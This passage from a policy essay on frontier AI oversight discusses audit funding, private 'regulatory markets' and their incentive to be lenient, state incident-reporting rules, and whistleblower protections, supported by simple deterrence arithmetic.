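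They list other ways to pay for audits, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by the regulator, but don't choose between them because there is little evidence. For AAL-3 they require only that someone other than the company pay. The evidence from Gujarat supports a central fund, at least when combined with random assignment and repeat checks. A levy of $30 million a year would pay for six audits at $5 million each, and a developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay at most 0.15% of that revenue.

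### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark would go further and let private companies do most of the regulating. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators that could show they achieved those outcomes. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete for business by inventing better methods, such as software that continuously samples a company's transactions. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies such a regulator would oversee.

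Like Ball's certifiers, private regulators might compete by being lenient. Suppose a regulator caught being lenient loses a licence worth $30 million in future profits, and a lenient verdict would win it a client worth $3 million. If the government detects leniency in 80 percent of the lenient verdicts it checks, it has to check more than one verdict in eight to make leniency unprofitable. But a developer with $500 million at stake could offer a contract worth $50 million. Even if the government checked every verdict, the regulator would expect to lose only $24 million.

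The government could cap fees to prevent this, although a developer could still reward a friendly regulator with other work. The government should also be suspicious of very low fees. In Gujarat, an audit fee below the cost of taking the measurements was a sign that the auditor hadn't taken them.

Judging private regulators by outcomes works for fraud because it happens every day, but it works badly for a disaster that a lax regulator's clients might avoid for years by luck. For frontier models, the government would therefore have to judge the regulators by repeating some of their tests.

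A regulatory market could keep most of its advantages even if developers could not choose their regulator. The licensor could assign developers to private regulators, and assign more to those whose findings held up best in repeat tests. Private regulators would still have a reason to develop better methods, but they would compete on accuracy. Developers could no longer leave a slow or incompetent regulator, so they would need a way to complain to the licensor.

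### Incident reports and whistleblowers

After approval, reports of accidents can reveal that the evidence was wrong. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, according to Latham & Watkins. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The Illinois deadline runs from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI reached that point a week after the attack had ended.

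The Illinois definition of an incident also leaves out events a licensor would urgently want to know about. A theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, or causes a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. A developer whose most dangerous model was stolen could therefore have no duty to report it until the theft led to such harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, similarly concludes that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

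Developers also need a reason to report incidents. Suppose a report leads to restrictions that cost the developer $100 million, and the licensor discovers a quarter of the incidents that developers hide. The penalty for hiding one then has to exceed $400 million. If the licensor treats prompt reports leniently, so that reporting costs only $10 million, a penalty of just over $40 million is enough. The licensor can't always be lenient, though, because some incidents show that the model should no longer be on sale.

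Employees may know about a false report long before any accident. Suppose ten people know that a developer has hidden a result, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of telling the licensor. The chance that at least one does is 40 percent. Adding this to an audit that catches a quarter of lies raises the chance of detection to 55 percent and reduces the penalty needed from $2 billion to about $910 million. But colleagues' decisions aren't independent, and in a company where people fear for their jobs, all ten may keep quiet.

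According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose violations, and from using contracts or company rules to prevent such disclosures. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who saw someone delete a test result would not have this protection.

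Legal protection doesn't compensate whistleblowers for a lost career or company shares that may be worth millions. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying them bounties for revealing hidden computing or theft. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. At those rates, a $2 billion fine would fund a reward of at least $200 million, while Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation would fund at most $300,000.
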